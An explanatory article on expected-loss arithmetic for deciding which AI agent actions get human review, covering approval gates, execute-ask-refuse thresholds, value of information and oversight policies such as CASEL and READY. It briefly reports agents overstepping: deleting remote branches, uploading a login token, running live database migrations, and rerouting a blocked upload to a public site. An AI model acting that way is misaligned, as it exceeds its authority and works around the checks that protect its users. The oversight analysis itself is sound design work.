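# Expected-loss models for setting human review thresholds on AI agent actions

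## The approval decision and the basic threshold

An expected-loss model for human review determines which of an AI agent's actions a person should check before they take effect. It compares the average harm an action would do if unchecked with the cost of checking it, and sends the action to a person when the harm is larger. Engineers first worked out the arithmetic decades before AI agents existed, for machines that read printed characters.

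An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works through a task by choosing its own steps. An action is a step that changes something outside the agent, such as a payment, a command or a sent message. Many steps, such as reading a file or looking up an order, are not actions. An approval gate holds an action until a person approves or rejects it. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of a support agent that tries to cancel a customer's order. The developer has marked the cancelling function as needing approval, so when the agent calls it, the software records an interruption, leaves the order unchanged and saves the state of the run. Once someone approves or rejects the cancellation, the run resumes from the same point, even if the decision comes much later.

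The developer therefore has to choose which functions to mark. Marking all of them is cautious but takes a lot of reviewers' time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that these prompts put dozens or hundreds of decisions a day in front of developers, who approved 97% of them. Business users who replaced the prompts with an automated check shipped about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), though some of that gap may come from who chose to switch. The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading the prompts, since a careful reviewer of an agent that is right 97% of the time would approve just as often. In either case, people spent most of their review effort on actions they approved.

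Reviewing nothing also costs money, but less predictably. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from an internal log of agents overstepping. One agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to run migrations on a live database. Such a log is good evidence of the kinds of harm to expect but poor evidence of how often they happen per thousand actions, and a sensible policy needs both. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the approval gate as a dilemma in which too many prompts lead people to approve by reflex and too few let the agent do irreversible damage. This dilemma has no general solution, but it can often be solved for a particular action with numerical estimates.

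### From a bet to a threshold

Suppose someone has to roll a die and pay $60 if it lands on six. The expected loss is the average payment over many rolls, which is $10 a roll because a six comes up one time in six. Paying a friend $3 to take over the roll is therefore a good deal, but paying $12 is a bad one, even though it would sometimes avoid a $60 payment.

The decision to review an agent's action depends on three quantities. The error probability, *p*, is the chance that the proposed action is wrong, given what is known before the agent carries it out. The loss, *L*, is the average cost if a wrong action goes through. The review cost, *c*, is the cost of one human check, including the reviewer's time and the delay.

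Assume for now a perfect reviewer, who stops every wrong action and passes every correct one. There are two options:

- Carry out the action unchecked. With probability *p* it is wrong and costs *L*; otherwise it costs nothing. The expected loss is *pL*.
- Send it to the reviewer. The check costs *c* whether or not the action was wrong, and no harm gets through. The expected loss is *c*.

Review is the cheaper option when *pL* > *c*. Dividing both sides by *L* gives the basic rule:

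*p* > *c*/*L*

The ratio *c*/*L* is the review threshold, the error probability above which an action goes to a person. If *p* equals the threshold, the two options cost the same. Doubling both *c* and *L* leaves the threshold unchanged. If a check costs more than the error it could prevent, such as $3 to prevent a $2 error, the threshold is above 100% and no action of that kind is worth checking.

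Software often reports its confidence, the estimated chance that it is right, instead of its chance of error. Confidence is 1 − *p*, so the agent should act without asking only if its confidence is at least 1 − *c*/*L*. If the loss from a mistake is four times the cost of a check, for instance, the agent should act alone when its confidence is at least 75%.

### A company with 10,000 actions a month

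A hypothetical company uses an agent to refund customers, pay suppliers, and occasionally change the bank details on file for a supplier. Those changes are seldom wrong, but a wrong one can send later payments to a stranger's account. Reviewing any of these actions takes three minutes and costs $3.

| Action | Number per month | *p* | *L* | *pL* | Threshold *c*/*L* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
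| Refund | 7,000 | 2% | $40 | $0.80 | 7.5% | carry out |
| Supplier payment | 2,900 | 0.5% | $2,000 | $10 | 0.15% | review |
| Change of supplier bank details | 100 | 0.2% | $50,000 | $100 | 0.006% | review |

Reviewing all 10,000 actions would cost $30,000 a month and take 500 hours. Reviewing none would cost $44,600 on average: $5,600 from wrong refunds, $29,000 from wrong payments and $10,000 from wrong bank details. Under the basic rule, the company allows the refunds without review and reviews the other 3,000 actions. This costs $14,600, with $5,600 from wrong refunds and $9,000 from reviews.

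The agent makes about 155 mistakes a month, 140 of them refunds, and the company lets all 140 through because catching them would cost $21,000 in checking and save only $5,600. The mistaken refunds make up nine tenths of the errors but only an eighth of the money at stake, so this would be a terrible policy only if the aim were to catch as many mistakes as possible.

Bank details are the opposite case. The agent gets only one change in 500 wrong, but checking all 100 changes each month costs $300 and saves $10,000 on average. In about four months out of five the reviewer will find no errors, so a manager could easily conclude, wrongly, that the checks are pointless.

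### Why a single confidence cut-off goes wrong

In the example, the agent is 98% sure of a refund, 99.5% sure of a supplier payment and 99.8% sure of a change of bank details. If it asked for review whenever its confidence fell below a single cut-off for all actions, it would ask about refunds first, and those are the actions least worth checking.

With a single cut-off of 99%, people spend $21,000 checking refunds, while supplier payments and bank details go through unchecked with an expected loss of $39,000. The total of $60,000 is higher than the cost of having no reviewers. Raising the cut-off to 99.7% sends supplier payments to review as well and lowers the total to $39,700. The lowest total for any single cut-off here is $30,000, which requires a cut-off so high that people review every action. That is about twice the cost of the basic rule. With separate thresholds, the required confidence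 is 92.5% for refunds, 99.85% for supplier payments and 99.994% for bank details.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Its rule is to review a field when confidence is below 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*, where *r* is the chance that an error remains after review. With a perfect reviewer, *r* is zero and the formula reduces to the basic rule. Lonkar notes that a universal confidence threshold is not generally optimal because *L* differs from field to field.

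Practical guides often add tests to the single confidence cut-off instead of replacing it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has an agent escalate if its confidence is below a fixed level, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost is over a spending limit. The last two tests roughly account for the size of the harm, but each is all-or-nothing, so an irreversible action goes to a person even when it is trivial and almost certainly right. The tests can also miss serious harm. A wrong change of bank details spends nothing and looks reversible, because anyone can type the old account number back in, but the money is lost later, when the next invoice is paid.

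### Where the rule comes from

VisionBib's *25.4.2 General Character Recognition Issues*, a bibliography, credits a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on character recognition with introducing rejection, the option of declining to classify a doubtful case. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives an optimum rule for rejecting and derives how errors fall as rejections rise. In the modern form given by *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), each rejection carries a fixed loss, and the classifier should reject whenever its best answer has a higher expected loss than that. If the loss from a wrong answer is set to 1, the fixed loss becomes *c*/*L*.

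Chow's machine chose between answering and declining, while *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) covers the wider problem of choosing between any two options when the two possible mistakes have different costs. The best choice is the option with the lowest expected cost, even if that means acting as if the less likely possibility were true. For example, a bank can be right to refuse a large card purchase that is probably legitimate. In Elkan's illustration, refusing a fraudulent purchase is worth $20 to the bank, refusing an honest one costs it $20 in annoyance, approving an honest one earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount. With these figures, refusing is the better choice when the chance of fraud is above about 15% for a $100 purchase, or about 4% for a $1,000 one.

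Sheng and Ling, in *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive*, give Elkan's threshold for the case where correct decisions cost nothing: the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss. Using *c* for the false alarm and *L* for the miss gives *c*/(*c* + *L*), which is too low for human review because a review costs *c* even when it finds a mistake. Missing a wrong action therefore costs the company only *L* − *c* more than reviewing it, so the denominator should be *c* + (*L* − *c*), and the threshold is *c*/*L* again. The difference is negligible for bank details, but it starts to matter when a check costs nearly as much as the error.

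DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, restated the rule for agents built on language models. Their agent makes a yes-or-no prediction, then either acts on it or passes the case to a person. They prove that a single threshold of 1 minus the ratio of labour cost to error cost minimizes expected cost, provided that the agent's confidence matches its real accuracy. The models they tested behaved as if they had very different thresholds. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a junior agent can hand its task to a senior agent. At the last step, if the senior is never wrong, the threshold is again 1 − *c*/*L*. Earlier in the task, the junior should hand over more readily, because doing so also saves the cost of its remaining steps.

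Negligence law has a test of the same form. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand made a barge owner's liability depend on whether the burden of precautions was less than the probability of an accident times the severity of the resulting injury. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies this test to people who oversee AI and counts the effort of checking as part of the burden.

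### What the rule takes for granted

The derivation assumes that someone knows *p*. A supplier payment with a 0.1% chance of being wrong should go through and one with a 0.2% chance should wait, but telling the two apart is hard. It requires good calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 2% of the actions given a 2% error probability turn out wrong. Ordinary classifiers are often poorly calibrated. When Sheng and Ling searched the training data for the threshold that minimized loss, the threshold they found clearly beat Elkan's formula on nine of twelve data sets, and poor probability estimates are a likely reason. The example also gives every refund the same 2% chance of error, but real refunds vary. One with a 10% chance of error should go to a reviewer even though the average refund should not.

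*L* has to be known as well, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju list fixed, known costs among the limits of their own model. The $50,000 for bank details is an average, which could come from many losses of about that size or from a few enormous losses among many small ones. The rule sets the same threshold in both cases, but a company that one enormous loss would bankrupt needs to distinguish between them.

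The model also assumes that the reviewer catches every wrong action and never blocks a correct one. A reviewer who approves half of the wrong payments prevents only half of the loss the calculation assumes, and the review still costs $3.

The model also assumes that reviewers have unlimited time. The 3,000 reviews in the example take 150 hours a month, and the model sets the cost of each at $3 regardless of how many there are. If the company has only 50 hours available, the rule still marks 3,000 actions for review and provides no way to choose which 1,000 to review.

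Finally, the rule applies to each action separately, so it counts only the harm a check prevents in that action. But software mistakes tend to repeat. If a fault in a price list makes the agent overpay the same refund 500 times, a reviewer who catches the first overpayment and has the fault fixed saves far more than $40.

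## When to execute, ask or refuse

The basic rule compares executing an action with sending it to a person. Software can also refuse the action, which takes no reviewer time. In this model, refusing a wrong action causes no loss, but refusing a correct one does. For example, a supplier goes unpaid, and someone has to find out why and pay the bill another way. The blocking cost, *B*, is the loss from refusing a correct action. An action is correct with probability 1 − *p*, so refusing it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*B*.

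Suppose stopping a correct supplier payment costs the company $20. For a suspicious payment with a 5% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is $100 if the agent pays and $19 if the software refuses. Without a check, refusing is the better choice, so a $3 check saves $16. Under the basic rule, the saving would be $97 because the check is compared only with paying.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much the expected loss falls because someone learns something before deciding. Ronald Howard set out the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966), using the example of a company that is bidding for a construction contract and could pay to learn the lowest rival bid first. Knowing the rival bid is worth money only because the company would adjust its own bid in response.

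A human check also provides information, and it adds a loss of *c*. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) restate Howard's result as an inequality: on average, the best choice after hearing an answer is at least as good as the best choice before it. This holds because anyone who hears an answer can still make their original choice. The answer helps only if it could change that choice.

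A fact can lower the profit an AI agent should expect without changing its best plan. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 43 planning tasks in which a person knows facts missing from an agent's records. In one task, the agent plans a candy blend, and its records have the wrong prices for glucose and maltose syrup. The true glucose price cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so the agent gains nothing by asking about it. Asking about maltose is useful because its true price changes the best blend. The four language models they tested were poor at telling such facts apart, uncovering 39–52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32–41% of the facts that didn't.

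### Two thresholds

Without a check, the software should carry out the action or refuse it, whichever has the lower expected loss. A perfect check removes that loss, so its value is the smaller of the two amounts:

min(*pL*, (1 − *p*)*B*)

A real reviewer makes mistakes, so a real check is worth less than this.

A check is worth most when the expected losses from executing and refusing are equal. This happens at *p* = *B*/(*L* + *B*), where the check is worth *LB*/(*L* + *B*). Below that value of *p*, the software would execute the action without a check, and the check's value rises with *p*. Above it, the software would refuse, and the value falls as *p* rises.

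The same pattern appears in many other decisions. Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, reviews results showing that, under certain conditions, perfect information is worth most to someone who is indifferent between two options. In his example, an oil company expects a well to be worth $10 million, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and knowing the true value before drilling is worth about $4 million. If the expected value were zero, the company would be indifferent between drilling and not drilling, and the information would be worth about $8 million by Bickel's formula.

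Asking is worthwhile when the check is worth more than *c*, which requires both amounts to exceed *c*:

*pL* > *c*, so *p* > *c*/*L*

(1 − *p*)*B* > *c*, so *p* < 1 − *c*/*B*

The software should therefore carry out the action when *p* is below *c*/*L*, ask when *p* is between *c*/*L* and 1 − *c*/*B*, and refuse when *p* is higher. The lower threshold is the same as in the basic rule. The upper one doesn't depend on *L* because, without a check, the software would refuse there, so a check can only help by letting a correct action go ahead.

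If *c* is greater than *LB*/(*L* + *B*), the range for asking disappears. The software then carries out actions with *p* below *B*/(*L* + *B*) and refuses the rest. This threshold is Sheng and Ling's formula with blocking as the false alarm, which applies because refusing causes a loss only when the action was correct. Since *LB*/(*L* + *B*) is always less than both *L* and *B*, the software should never ask if either kind of mistake causes a smaller loss than a check.

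These formulas treat a $2,000 loss as exactly 100 times as bad as a $20 loss. This assumption matters when a company compares checks across departments. The value of information is commonly measured by the most one should pay for it or by the rise in expected utility. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* shows that these two measures are sure to rank information the same way across different decisions only if losses count in proportion to their size.

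### Supplier payments with two blocking costs

For supplier payments, *L* is $2,000 and *c* is $3. The table gives the expected loss from each choice at blocking costs of $20 and $2.

| *p* | Carry out | Ask | Refuse, *B* = $20 | Best choice | Refuse, *B* = $2 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $1 | $3 | $19.99 | carry out | $2.00 | carry out |
| 0.5% | $10 | $3 | $19.90 | ask | $1.99 | refuse |
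| 5% | $100 | $3 | $19.00 | ask | $1.90 | refuse |
| 90% | $1,800 | $3 | $2.00 | refuse | $0.20 | refuse |

With *B* at $20, the software should ask whenever *p* is between 0.15% and 85%. A check saves the most when *p* is about 1%, at $19.80 before its own cost. With *B* at $2, a check always saves less than $2, which is less than it costs, so the software should never ask and should refuse any payment with *p* above about 0.1%.

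The average supplier payment has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, so with *B* at $2 the software would refuse it. Because the company still has to pay its suppliers, *B* can be this low only if the agent has another cheap way to get the supplier paid, such as matching the invoice to a purchase order and resubmitting the payment with better evidence. The cost of refusing also includes any risk in the second attempt. If the new payment still has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, that adds $2 of expected loss, so refusing costs about $4 and the $3 check is again the cheapest choice.

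### Why some products block instead of asking

Coding agents can often find another way to do a task with little effort. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that reviews each step before it runs. Safe steps go ahead, and when the classifier blocks a risky one, the agent tries a different approach. The classifier sometimes blocks harmless steps too, but *B* is small if the agent can find another command in a few seconds. A prompt, however, interrupts a developer who may be busy with something else. When *B* is low and *c* is high, asking may not be worthwhile at any error probability.

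According to Anthropic, Claude Code eventually goes back to asking for manual approval, after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This fits the model, since three blocks in a row suggest that the agent has no easy alternative and that *B* is higher than it seemed. Anthropic gives no loss estimates for these limits, so the model can explain the design but not the specific numbers.

Rerouting can also make things worse. In one case inside the company, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked that and prompted the user for a decision. Without a check on the second attempt, rerouting would have leaked the data.

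### LookOut, an early working system

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz described LookOut, a system built at Microsoft Research that worked alongside the email program Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, using a text classifier first trained on about 1,000 messages. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

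Horvitz began with four utilities, which are scores from zero to one for how good it is to act or do nothing when the user does or doesn't want help. Plotted against the probability that the user wants help, the expected utility of acting rises in a straight line from the score for an unwanted action to the score for a wanted one. The expected utility of doing nothing falls in a straight line. LookOut should act when the probability is above the point where the lines cross. In terms of losses, that point is *L*/(*L* + *B*), which is the same as an error probability of *B*/(*L* + *B*).

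Asking adds a third line to the graph. A needless question usually annoys people less than a needless calendar window, so this line starts above the one for acting. But asking someone who does want help is slightly worse than just helping, so it ends below that line. If the line for asking is the highest in the middle of the graph, there are two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and one between asking and acting. Horvitz gives asking a separate utility depending on whether the person wants help, whereas in the simpler model asking has the same loss *c* in both cases.

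The thresholds also depend on the user's situation. An unwanted window does more harm when the user is deep in another task, so LookOut should require a higher probability that the user wants help before acting. It can act at a lower probability when the screen is larger, because the window covers less of the user's work, or when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm. The company's thresholds change too. If the only person who can approve payments is in a meeting and interrupting her costs $12 instead of $3, the range for asking shrinks to between 0.6% and 40%, and the average supplier payment should go through unchecked.

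LookOut's users could set the utilities or choose the two thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that the thresholds still imply utilities. For example, a manager who picks 0.15% and 85% when a check costs $3 implicitly puts the loss from a wrong payment at $2,000 and the loss from blocking a correct one at $20. The manager can test the thresholds by checking whether those figures look right.

Horvitz's paper doesn't test whether these calculations worked better than a simpler rule, but researchers have since run such tests with language models. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents ask a question only when its estimated value exceeded the penalty for asking it. This did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings. In a guessing game with Gemini 2.5 Flash, though, it did worse at the two highest penalties. At the highest it scored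 −0.96, when never asking would have scored zero, so the agent lost more by asking than it gained from the answers. The method relies on the model's own probabilities, and those were less well calibrated for medical diagnoses than for guessing animals.

The agent built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also accounts for mistakes that a user can correct later. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer with little effort, the agent asked fewer questions and needed less user input than every other method in the comparison, even counting the corrections. An easy correction lowers *L*, which raises the lower threshold.

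### When one answer settles many actions

Like the basic rule, the two-threshold rule evaluates each action separately, so it undervalues an answer that also applies to later ones. Suppose the refund agent isn't sure whether company policy covers delivery charges. There is a 2% chance that it has misread the policy, and if so, it will get 500 refunds wrong this month at $40 each. For any single refund, asking would save $0.80 on average and cost $3, so under the rule the agent never asks. But one question would settle all 500 refunds and save $400 on average.

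If one answer settles *n* actions that are all right or all wrong together, it is worth *n* times as much as an answer about one action. Four refunds are enough to justify asking. It was never worth asking about a single supplier payment with a blocking cost of $2, but one answer that settles two average payments saves $3.98 and costs $3. The value doesn't add up this way when errors are unrelated, because an answer about one payment then gives no information about the next.

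The value of asking also falls as the work goes on. If the refund agent asks after paying 400 of the 500 refunds, the answer can save only $80. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by removing a detail from an agent's instructions and supplying it at different points in the task. On one set of tool-use tasks, agents that never learned a missing goal completed 40% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. Learning the goal a tenth of the way through raised this to 78%, but learning it halfway through raised it only to 44%.

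When the missing details were about which data to use, supplying them early helped less, raising success from 33% to 46%, and supplying them near the end lowered it to 25%. Free information can't hurt an ideal decision maker, so if that drop is real, these agents were bad at changing course. Some of the task groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

An agent that values each question separately can also miss answers that matter only in combination. In a ride-planning task from Tang and colleagues, a 25-minute limit on rides doesn't change the best plan if the agent knows only the original records, but it does once the agent knows the other missing facts. An agent that valued each question separately would never ask about the limit. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call their own one-step estimate myopic because it accounts for only the next answer.

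Agents have good reason to ask about plans before individual steps. Claude Code users approve nearly all of its requests to take a particular step, but according to Anthropic they reject 39% of the plans it shows them. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, but an answer about a plan changes what the agent does far more often than an answer about a step, and it affects everything that follows.

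A standing permission, such as letting the agent pay a particular supplier without asking, also applies one answer to many actions, so a mistake in the permission can affect all of them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an earlier test with simulated users in which a rule that suited one case didn't always fit a later one. Under the basic threshold, the company should stop asking about a supplier only if its later payments, given the earlier approval, have less than a 0.15% chance of being wrong. Approving one invoice is good evidence that the supplier is genuine, but weak evidence that the next invoice has the right amount.

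People also need to be able to withdraw a permission when circumstances change. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found that few let users edit or revoke permissions they had already granted, though most of the five commercial agents it examined did. Users can still grant overly broad permissions at the start. In June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a standing rule that allowed shell commands. Many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command, though auto mode ignores rules that broad.

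## Choosing among several checks or meeting a reliability target

A person is the most expensive check a company has, and often not the only one. Software can compare an invoice with the purchase order. It can also run a command in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where mistakes do no harm. An agent can ask the customer a clarifying question before it acts. Each option removes part of the expected loss and adds a cost, and the best one has the lowest sum of the two. If a check misses a share *m* of wrong actions and costs *k*, that sum is:

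*mpL* + *k*

Carrying out the action unchecked means *m* is 1 and *k* is zero. For a perfect reviewer, *m* is zero and *k* is the review cost *c*.

Suppose the company could buy an automated check that costs $0.20 per action, misses 40% of wrong actions and never blocks a correct one.

| Action | Carry out | Automated check | Person | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | $0.80 | $0.52 | $3 | automated check |
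| Supplier payment | $10 | $4.20 | $3 | person |
| Change of supplier bank details | $100 | $40.20 | $3 | person |

The software check saves $0.28 per refund, or $1,960 a month, even though having a person review refunds would cost more than it saves. The check also raises the threshold for human review. A person costs $2.80 more than the software and prevents only the 40% of the loss that the software would miss, so human review is worthwhile only if 0.4*pL* is more than $2.80. For supplier payments, the threshold rises from 0.15% to 0.35%. The average payment, at 0.5%, still goes to a person, but payments between 0.15% and 0.35% now go to the software.

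Checks also differ in which mistakes they can find. A sandbox can show that a command deletes the wrong files, but not that the customer wanted something else. Asking the customer can settle that, though it won't catch a mistyped account number.

### CASEL's rule and simulation

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, built this kind of sum into a program that sits between an agent and its tools. For each proposed action, the program estimates five things:

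- the error probability, calibrated on earlier actions
- the consequence of an error, from 0 to 1, based on the tool's usual severity and on details such as the amount of money involved
- whether the action only reads data, can be reversed, can be compensated for, or is irreversible
- how ambiguous the request is
- how out of date the agent's information is

If the request is too ambiguous, the program asks a clarifying question. If the information is too old, it reads the data again. Otherwise, it drops the options that don't suit the action, such as a sandbox for an irreversible transfer. It then picks the remaining option with the lowest sum of the expected harm left after the check, the weighted amount of computation, and the weighted demands on people.

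Suppose a search and an irreversible transfer each have a 20% chance of being wrong, with consequences of 0.1 and 0.9 respectively. With cost weights of 0.02 for computing and 0.015 for people, the search scores 0.02 unchecked and about 0.03 with automated verification, so it proceeds unchecked. The transfer scores 0.18 unchecked, 0.096 with verification and 0.061 with human approval, so it goes to a person for approval. A gate based only on uncertainty would treat both actions the same way.

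Zhang and colleagues tested the rule in 20 separate random runs of a simulation. Each run had 6,000 test tasks of 20 actions, or 120,000 actions in total. A task counted as harmful if at least one action with a consequence of 0.45 or more went wrong. All the rules in this table chose from the same checks and used the same amount of computing.

| Rule | Harmful tasks | Average harm per task | Actions sent to a person |
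|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by error probability | 14.75% | 0.184 | 6.9% |
| Rank by consequence | 4.38% | 0.136 | 13.8% |
| Rank by probability × consequence | 5.82% | 0.120 | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 0.123 | 8.7% |
| CASEL with a running risk budget | 11.82% | 0.167 | 4.3% |

CASEL halves the share of harmful tasks compared with the uncertainty gate. But a simpler gate that multiplies probability by consequence does slightly better on both measures of harm, so most of the gain comes from that multiplication, which the basic rule already includes. CASEL's fuller calculation mainly saves people's time, since the simpler gate sends them 45% more actions. The value of that saving depends on how much human review costs. The simulation's weights make human approval less than three times as expensive as automated verification, whereas in the company's example a person costs 15 times as much as the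 software.

The choice of checks mattered as much as the ranking. With only automated verification available, no rule got the share of harmful tasks below 15%. Even verifying every action, which took twice as much computing, left it at 15.47%.

The running risk budget adds up the estimated harm of every unchecked action. Once the total would pass a limit, the program has to check further actions. The budget made results worse because it often ran out late in a task, and the program then checked low-risk actions. Those checks couldn't undo risks the agent had already taken. The budgeted version sent fewer actions to people, but it caused no less harm than plain CASEL would with the same number of approvals.

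All these figures depend on the assumption that verification misses 42% of errors, a sandbox 15% and a person 4%. Zhang and colleagues did not measure these rates. When they halved the effectiveness of every check, CASEL's rate of harmful tasks rose to 21.0%, still below the uncertainty gate's 24.3%, so the ranking of the rules is more trustworthy than the percentages.

The same caution applies to their test of clarifying questions. They made the user's intent unclear in 10% of actions and assumed that a question removes 95% of the resulting errors, human approval removes half, and verification and sandboxes remove none. With the same amount of computing, allowing questions cut the share of harmful tasks from 18.5% to 8.4%. A large gain was likely because the other checks were assumed to remove far fewer of these errors.

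### Meeting a target at the lowest cost

CASEL and the basic rule both need a figure for harm. A company that can't agree on one may prefer to set a target, such as getting 99% of payments right, and look for the cheapest way to meet it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* contrasts Chow's model, which assigns a loss to each rejected case, with a 2005 model by Pietraszek that doesn't need one. Pietraszek's classifier answers as many cases as it can while keeping the error rate among its answers below a target.

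Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, use a target to judge whether an AI agent is ready for work. Their method, READY, finds the cheapest oversight policy under which the agent and its reviewers together reach a stated reliability. They tried it on 16 AI systems and 750 clinical audits. One audit question was whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence. The policy accepts verdicts at or above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a clinician, so the overall reliability is:

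share accepted × accuracy of accepted verdicts + share reviewed × reviewer success

Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's threshold on half of the cases, aiming five points above the target to leave a margin, and tested it on the other half. No clinician reviewed the cases. The main results assume that a reviewer gets 90% of them right.

Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To meet a 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence better distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong verdict, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4.

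Both systems overshot the target, partly because the agents stated few distinct confidence levels, which left few possible thresholds. At an achieved reliability of 85%, the gap is wider, with people reviewing 29.6% of cases for Sonnet 5 and 59.2% for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, and at the 76% target the method sent all of its cases to people.

The results change a great deal with the assumed quality of the reviewers. The last column averages all 16 systems over 31 different targets.

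| Assumed reviewer success | Review needed, Sonnet 5 (76% target) | Review needed, GPT-5.4 (76% target) | Average review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% | 76.3% |
| 85% | 29.6% | 49.9% | 65.1% |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% | 53.0% |
| 95% | 25.6% | 29.3% | 44.6% |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% | 38.9% |

The two systems need almost the same amount of review when reviewers are perfect, but GPT-5.4 needs far more when reviewers are weak. Reviewer accuracy also limits what any policy can achieve. If reviewers are right 90% of the time and the accepted verdicts are less accurate than that, no threshold can raise overall accuracy above 90%.

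When reviewers get worse, an expected-loss rule sends them fewer cases because each review prevents less harm. A fixed reliability target instead requires more reviews, because each one contributes less towards meeting it.

### The price implied by a target

A target contains no figure for the loss from an error, but the cheapest way of meeting it implies one. Suppose a reviewer is right with probability *a* and the agent's answer is right with probability *s*. Review raises the chance of a correct result by *a* − *s*, so it is worth its cost when (*a* − *s*)*L* > *c*. To meet a target cheaply, a company reviews the least reliable answers first and stops when it reaches the target. For the last answer it reviews, the cost per error avoided is:

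*c*/(*a* − *s*)

An expected-loss rule with this value of *L* would stop at the same point. If a clinician's review costs $30, the clinician is right 90% of the time, and the borderline verdict has a 70% chance of being right, the target implies that an error costs $150. If a wrong audit does more than $150 of damage, the target is too low.

*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) likewise shows that when a classifier may decline only a limited share of cases, the best classifier is also the best one for some fixed cost of declining. The paper's algorithm therefore searches for that cost, halving the range at each step.

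When errors differ in size, meeting a single accuracy target can cost more than having no reviewers. Suppose a manager wants 99% of the company's 10,000 monthly actions to be right. Without review, about 155 are wrong, so reviewers have to stop 55 of them. The cheapest way to find 55 errors is to check about 2,700 refunds, because refunds are wrong most often. This costs about $8,200 and prevents about $2,200 of losses, while supplier payments and bank details go through unchecked. Review and the remaining losses then total about $50,600 a month, compared with $44,600 without reviewers. The basic rule misses the target because it lets 140 wrong refunds through, but its total cost is $14,600.

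The 99% target implies a price of $150 for every error. That is too high for a $40 refund and far too low for a $50,000 change of bank details. Setting separate targets for each kind of action would avoid most of this mismatch, and READY also allows an extra limit on severe losses. When a contract or a regulator has already set the target, calculating the implied price is still a useful test of it, much like working out the utilities behind LookOut's thresholds.

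### Handing over during a task

An agent may also notice partway through a task that it is likely to fail. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* gives a threshold for a junior agent that can hand over to a senior one. Let *b* be the junior's current chance of success and *q* the senior's. Handing over costs *c*, each further step by the junior costs *k*, and *n* steps remain. The two expected costs are:

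- hand over now: *c* + (1 − *q*)*L*
- let the junior finish: *nk* + (1 − *b*)*L*

Handing over is cheaper when:

*b* < *q* − *c*/*L* + *nk*/*L*

The last term, the saving from the junior's unused steps, makes the threshold highest at the start. But the formula only compares handing over now with never handing over. The junior could also work a little longer, see how the task is going, and then decide.

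The paper measures the value of waiting in a simulation of 40,000 tasks with up to 40 steps each. The senior succeeds 90% of the time, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.15 for a handover and 0.002 for each step. The formula's threshold starts at 83% and falls to 75%. Since the junior begins with a 60% chance of success, the formula hands over 62% of tasks at the first step. A rule that allows for waiting has a threshold that starts at 2%, rises to 8% and then jumps to 75% at the last step. It hands over 40% of tasks instead of 68%, gets 96.0% right instead of 93.4%, and loses less on steps and handovers. If the loss per step is ten times as large, waiting is no longer worthwhile and the best rule hands over at the start.

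Waiting is fairly safe in this model because an unfinished answer harms nobody. A payment agent, however, might send several wrong payments while it gathers evidence about its own competence, so it should hand over sooner.

Both rules also fail if the junior is confidently wrong. In the simulation, when 30% of the tasks that the junior would fail looked like successes, handovers became rarer even though more were needed, and accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%.

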